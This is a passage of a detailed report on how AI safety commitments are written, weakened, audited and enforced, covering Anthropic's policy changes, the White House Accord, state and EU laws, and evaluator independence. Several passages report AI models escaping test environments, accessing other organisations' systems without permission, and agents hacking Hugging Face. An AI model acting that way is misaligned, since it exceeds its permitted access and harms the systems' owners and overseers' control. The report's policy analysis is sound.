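OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but it settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it already had a model to release. A compliance reviewer would need a rule for such cases, for instance that the plain text applies until the company publishes an amendment. Otherwise a company can pass almost any review by explaining afterwards what it meant.

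### How Anthropic changed its promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This was a limit on absolute risk, although nobody had put a number on the acceptable level. The one exception was that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

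Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it treats as plans that can change, and a risk report every three to six months. It recommends the strictest safeguards for the whole industry but no longer promises to adopt them alone. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considers itself the leader in AI and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

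Suppose Anthropic concludes that its next model would carry a significant risk of catastrophe that it can't yet reduce. Under the old policy, it had to wait unless the exception applied. Under the new one, it has to wait if it is ahead of its rivals but may proceed if a rival is level with it. Competition, which used to matter only in the exception, is now part of the main rule. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead.

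Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped in 2023. Some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for a company to achieve without government help. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, defended it on similar grounds and argued that companies should be able to revise such policies as they learn more.

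The argument that one developer's pause could make the world less safe depends on how much riskier the other developers become. If four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or 5.9%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other three above about 2.7%.

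That could happen if the developer that stopped had been producing safety research the others used, or setting a standard they felt obliged to match. The argument is also stronger for a developer that is much safer than its rivals. If its own risk was 0.5%, its pause would be harmful once the others' risk rose above about 2.2% each. But most developers would probably describe themselves as safer than their rivals, so outsiders need evidence before accepting this argument from any of them.

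Critics see the change as a broken promise. The index's reviewers accused the industry of "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse what it called a "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments. The Midas Project also criticised the new policy. The old promise was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when it became hard to keep, and a company that revises such a promise as competition intensifies gives others less reason to trust its next one.

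The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave a mixed assessment. Both sides are partly right. A promise that a company will not keep is worse than an honest statement of its plans, because governments may rely on the promise and postpone their own rules. Regular risk reports also give outsiders more to examine than a bare statement that a model is below a threshold. However, Anthropic could have started publishing the reports without giving up its commitment to stop.

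According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' conduct. In a 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

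By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute noted that these statements were conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The companies did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. Two companies that each promise to stop if the other does can both keep that promise without ever stopping.

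### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest joint promise, the Accord, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later statements name SpaceX. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

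The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
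2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking followed several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended environment.

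The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who checks whom. But it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop, since none of its four layers sets a level of risk or ability at which a company must hold back a model. The board committee must see that problems are fixed, but The National Law Review points out that nothing specifies what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious one. The Accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent.

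The companies set the first dates on 3 December. Each is to hire an auditor by the end of the month, form the internal team, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. The commitment on board oversight, due with the minimum internal standards on 31 January 2027, is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan noted that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

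A company can therefore meet all of the December deadlines by appointing people and publishing a plan. Outsiders will be able to check some of this within weeks, but they will learn little from it about whether the controls work.

### Which laws hold companies to their own words

The Accord has no legal force of its own, but several laws now apply to what developers write in their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework.

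The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI broke the law by breaking its own rule.

SB 53 lets each developer decide most of what its safety framework says. A developer may also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to avoid firm promises, since a plan that may change exposes them to less legal risk than a commitment to stop. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped a larger share of their emissions targets than companies elsewhere, possibly for a similar reason. Anthropic's revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law prompted it.

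New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the approach of California's SB 53 but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

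The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and report on their models to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must meet the same legal duties another way. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

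The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act also sets its own requirements, which a company can't avoid by writing a weaker framework.

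American consumer law may apply to the Accord as well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a suggestion that the FTC could use this power against developers that break their public promises. Such a case would be easier to bring over a specific statement. If a company said it had hired an auditor but had not, the FTC could prove the statement false. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the companies chose in the Accord.

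Cato's writers broadly welcomed the Accord but asked who would decide whether controls are robust and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. They worried that, without clear limits, the government could punish developers with little justification. The Accord also doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it, including any new developer that might overtake the current leaders.

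## Can an auditor be trusted when the audited company chooses and pays it?

Under the White House Accord, each AI developer hires the auditor that will check its controls. Most audits, including those of company accounts, work this way, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement distorts audits and what changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

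### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In 1996, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The court added several safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

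*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards didn't make the reports reliable. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

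The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
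2. Pay: a central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

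Late in the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the back-checks showed 59% of them above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% there.

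Across all pollutants, about 56 of every 100 readings under the old system were really within the limit, but auditors reported that about 85 were. Under the new system, this gap of 29 readings shrank to about 5. The improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14% there.

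A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, found that average pollution had also fallen at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once.

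Duflo and colleagues couldn't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all four. Second-year figures suggest that pay for accuracy had its own effect, but the researchers didn't vary it randomly. They argued that the changes supported one another. If nobody had checked the readings, a plant could easily have undermined the higher pay with a bribe. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment would have done little good if the fee had been too low to pay for any measurements.

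The researchers cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries or countries. AI evaluators work under more public scrutiny than small audit firms in Gujarat and seem less likely to invent test results. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has subtler options, such as describing a serious problem as minor.

### What affects the violations auditors record

Multinational companies often have auditors inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the company or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all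 its members were men.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. A factory that pays for its own audit may treat its workers better, and a factory being audited again may have fixed what the auditor found the first time. But the result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, and the other results suggest that money isn't the only problem. Short and colleagues argued that returning auditors tend to recheck the areas they flagged last time and may grow close to the managers. They also cited research finding that auditors were more lenient when they could sell the client other services.

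A lenient or careless audit can have terrible consequences. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI developers choose their own evaluators but do not always pay them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although they have given it free access to their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports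 that METR's donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and that it discloses in every public report whether it received funding.

Accenture, a consulting company, has the most conventional arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic chose it to evaluate models from inside Anthropic and will pay for the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

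Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's money, but Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the work, could come to depend on it. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report could drive some of those customers away. Short and colleagues described a similar conflict of interest among auditors that sell other services.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for the company's evaluators. They need expertise in testing the most advanced models and an understanding of how tests can mislead, and they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, and the one on equity matters more now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market. But Gujarat's auditors also had sensible rules, and the plants they audited still chose and paid them.

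An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to the company's models, records and staff, and a company that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know this privileged access has a downside.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

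The developers' control over publication changed several times in 2026. In February and March, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence the report disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR also said that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

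In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

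Ten days later, Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's.

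METR is at the highest level. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed.

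Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out after this announcement but under other terms. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), drew on much more internal data, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

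| Evaluator and developer | Who pays the evaluator | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | METR's donors | Approved the release of non-public evidence; no editorial control |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's donors | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | METR's donors | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |
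| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | METR's donors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio's funders, sometimes with a payment from the company for costs | Must approve publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership |
| OpenAI's stated terms for evaluators | Varies | Redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text; evaluators can disclose major redactions |

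Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. This is less reassuring about the arrangement than about this review, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks. The reviews that do appear can therefore make evaluators look freer than they are. Anthropic still has a veto over evaluators at its lowest level, including SecureBio. The company told Reuters that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review.

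The right to disclose redactions at least lets readers know that something is missing. In November, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the missing material, which explained what was speeding up Anthropic's research, would help others go faster too.

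McCandlish's concern is reasonable, since rivals could use such details to move faster, which might increase the danger. But the company making the argument also profits from the secrecy. A second evaluator could settle such disputes by reading the full version and stating publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view.

Evaluators may also soften a report without any formal demand. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information,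 nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that some of their decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, a fear that evaluators can have even if they are funded by donations.

### METR's ties and size

Some critics doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, lists personal connections that the New York Post had reported. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties as a student to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Amodei's sister Daniela, also an Anthropic co-founder, married Holden Karnofsky, who founded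 two organisations linked to the movement and now works at Anthropic.

The article doesn't identify any finding that METR changed or suppressed because of these ties. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, for example, it reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. Still, a shared outlook could affect which risks METR looks for without anyone intending it. Using evaluators from several backgrounds would be a better safeguard than looking for people with no connections, because experience with advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and research groups.

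METR is also small for the work it is taking on. Its test of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents took one METR employee and one Redwood employee three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*. Money is becoming less of a constraint, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year. People at METR have argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than METR's size does. The larger team at Anthropic will help test that argument.

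A small evaluator that works with several rivals also holds secrets that others want. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Developers also worry that evaluators' staff could leak information. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

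Both would have drawbacks. Staff may speak less openly with a colleague in the room. An evaluator confined to one developer would find it harder to end the engagement, and can't easily compare that developer with others, as the nuclear industry's reviewers do when they rate plants. A cooling-off period for individuals would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks, provided the organisation could still work for several developers.

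### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An embedded evaluator depends on what employees tell it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

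The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's lack of care, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

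The public record doesn't show who is right about the three dismissals at OpenAI. A company can have good reason to fire someone for mishandling secrets, even if the person who received them is an approved evaluator. But other employees now know that contact with an evaluator came up in the dispute, and some may decide that it is safer to say little. A developer could reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and how. In September, evaluators published a letter, since signed by more than 200 researchers, that called for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings. In October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff.

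### Which of the Gujarat changes would work for AI

Random assignment needs a common body that no developer controls, which would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each developer. The list would have to be long enough to make the draw unpredictable. A developer acting alone could appoint an evaluator for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and give up the right to end the contract or restrict access early. A harsh report would then be less risky for the evaluator, at least until the term was nearly over. The results from supplier factories suggest that some of the evaluator's staff should change during the term, even if the organisation doesn't.

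Paying auditors from a central pool also requires a common body. The cost is manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-level audit costs $1 million or more, so a levy of $3 million a year on each of the Accord's six signatories would raise $18 million, probably enough to audit each of them and carry out many back-checks. A developer acting alone can pay a flat fee in advance so that the fee doesn't depend on the report, but it still decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

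A developer could start back-checks now by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the tests and publish any differences. The developer would need to keep a copy of the model and safeguards that the first evaluator tested, because it may have changed both since then. However, both evaluators would hope for more work from the same company. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat did not hope for more work from the plants, because they never audited them. A common body could require the same separation between auditors and back-checkers.

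Pay for accuracy is the hardest to copy, because it requires a correct answer to check the auditor's against. The colleges could measure a plant's dust again, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a disaster. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI evaluators, that could mean hiding a gap in the activity logs or supplying a model trained to misbehave in rare situations, then paying more to those who notice. A developer could run such a test alone, though it would be tempted to plant faults that are easy to find. An evaluator who passed would also have shown only that it can catch the kinds of fault the tester thought to plant.

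The full package of audit reforms worked in Gujarat, but there it was backed by a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Under the Accord, by contrast, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's own board.

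## Which parts of an AI safety commitment can an outside reviewer check?

Even an auditor who is free to report bad news needs something definite to check. Safety frameworks contain promises about dates and documents, which are easy to check, and promises about risk, on which experts disagree. Homewood and colleagues designed a compliance review that breaks a framework into small tests. Anthropic has promised a similar review about once a year.

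### Six decisions in a compliance review

The company first chooses a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as candidates. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) scored high on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know AI well but had never done a compliance review. An accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluator as a subcontractor, although it may then be less clear which of them is to blame if something is missed.

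The company also decides what the reviewer may see. If it has promised that a senior officer will approve every release, a reviewer can use an organisation chart to confirm that the officer exists and approval emails to confirm that the officer signed. Interviews may reveal that the officer signed without reading the test results, and system logs can show whether the tests had finished before the officer signed. Giving the reviewer more access also exposes more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

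Next, someone has to translate the framework into tests, because its wording can leave important details open. A promise to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report, for example, doesn't specify how much feedback, from whom or by when. The company can replace such a promise with controls, which are yes-or-no items like those for safety cases in the first section. These might require the company to send the draft to two named outside experts ten working days before the decision, and to answer each of their comments in the final memo.

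A reviewer could also grade each process on a five-level maturity scale. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities, level 1 means little or no forecasting, and level 3 means a consistent process that managers use in their decisions. Companies often aim for level 3. Homewood and colleagues thought this method probably went beyond what a compliance review needs.

The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls that the reviewer tests, so the controls can require less than the original promise. For example, a promise to "consult experts" could become the control "send one email to one expert", and the company would pass by sending that email. The reviewer should therefore compare the controls with the promise before testing them.

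The remaining decisions are what to disclose, how to respond to a bad finding, and when to hold the review. The table shows the least and most demanding packages that Homewood and colleagues suggested.

| Decision | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in each field |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and other high-level sources | These plus internal records, interviews, system logs and the models |
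| Test | The framework's own wording | A detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | A statement that the review took place | A public summary, with fuller results for governments, large customers and industry bodies |
| Response to a bad finding | No delay to any work | Delay to certain work until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Even the comprehensive package lets a company continue despite failures outside the key areas, so the company should name those areas before the review starts. Annual reviews are also weakened because staff may behave better when they expect a reviewer. If reviews took place before major releases, staff would be most careful when the risk was highest, but companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a release.

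The choices also depend on each other. For example, a reviewer who sees only high-level documents can't test detailed controls. Homewood and colleagues thought leading developers could manage the minimalist package, or one between the two, for a first review. The minimalist package would show little more than that the right committees and documents exist.

### Four clauses in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Four of its clauses show that commitments quickly become harder to check as their subject shifts from paperwork to risk.

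Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Two auditors would agree on whether it had done so, because they could check the publication dates. They would need more evidence to tell whether a report was complete. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal models that it has determined pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. An auditor would ask for a list of the models in internal use and the reasons for leaving any out. Two auditors would agree on whether Anthropic had given reasons, but they might disagree about whether the reasons were good.

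Anthropic promises to send the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to its board, and to ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. An auditor would need the dated messages to check this, and two auditors would agree on what the messages show. Anthropic only has to ask, so a late comment doesn't by itself breach the clause. According to Reuters, SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of the August report in mid-October.

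The outside review is also compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, requests it. The second is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that heavy, so two auditors could agree on every date and still disagree about whether Anthropic had to hold the review.

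An auditor could check a commitment to share unredacted reports with at least 200 staff by comparing the distribution list with staff records. Two auditors would agree on the number once they had settled whether "share" means sending the report or only giving people permission to open it. The number matters because employees who see the full report can object if the public version hides too much, but the commitment doesn't specify which employees must be among the 200. An auditor could learn more by asking a random sample of recipients whether they had read the report and knew how to raise a concern.

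Before checking the clause that calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, an auditor would have to work out whether it binds Anthropic. The clause appears mainly in the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. It becomes binding if, for instance, Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but checking for such a lead would require evidence about other companies' unreleased models.

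If the clause does apply, the auditor would need the argument and the tests and monitoring data behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an argument can look like. Its case on misaligned models rests on eight main claims. One is that there is "very unlikely" to be severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

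Suppose one auditor reads the evidence and puts the chance of such misalignment at 2% and the chance that the safeguards would fail at 30%. The combined risk is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%. Another auditor reads the same evidence and estimates 8% and 45%, which gives 3.6%, six times as much. Both could accept Anthropic's wording. They would also have to decide how much risk a "strong argument" may leave, because the policy gives no figure.

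Anthropic's policy limits its yearly compliance review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the outside reviewers who conduct the adequacy review of the risk reports have to judge the outcomes.

A promise about safeguards can be easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal for the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to have an internal method of finding ways around these filters by January 2027, one at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

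An auditor could repeat that comparison. Two auditors might still disagree about whether a few serious flaws count for more than many small ones, or whether bounties on biological weapons filters are enough for a goal that also named chemical weapons. But they would be arguing about recorded results. The drawback is that Anthropic graded itself and doesn't treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments.

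### What auditors need at each assurance level

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, and the evidence an auditor needs for a single clause depends on the level. To check that 200 employees received a report, an auditor at level 1, the lowest, might accept a signed statement from the company. A level 2 auditor would look at the distribution records and interview some of the recipients. A level 3 auditor could inspect the system that controls access to the report, and a level 4 auditor would also check whether anyone had falsified the system's logs.

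| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; sees selected documents and interviews key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2 | Partial access to the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for this release |
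| 3 | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no hidden training runs above an agreed size |
| 4 | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might test the main public model thoroughly but never see a riskier one that staff use internally. The company might give the model a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still help when other software breaks the task into many small steps. The public product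 might be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users and the best work reached level 1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 but were much less certain about the higher levels. They suggested that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

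METR's team inside Anthropic now has access closer to level 2. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Boero. Besides access, a level 2 audit requires the auditor to repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use.

People at METR and other organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote auditing helped write the proposal, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But their description of level 1 is more credible because it is unflattering to existing work. Greater access would help two auditors agree on facts, such as how often Anthropic's monitoring misses a problem, but the auditors could still disagree about what level of risk is acceptable.

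### Which audit features carry over to AI

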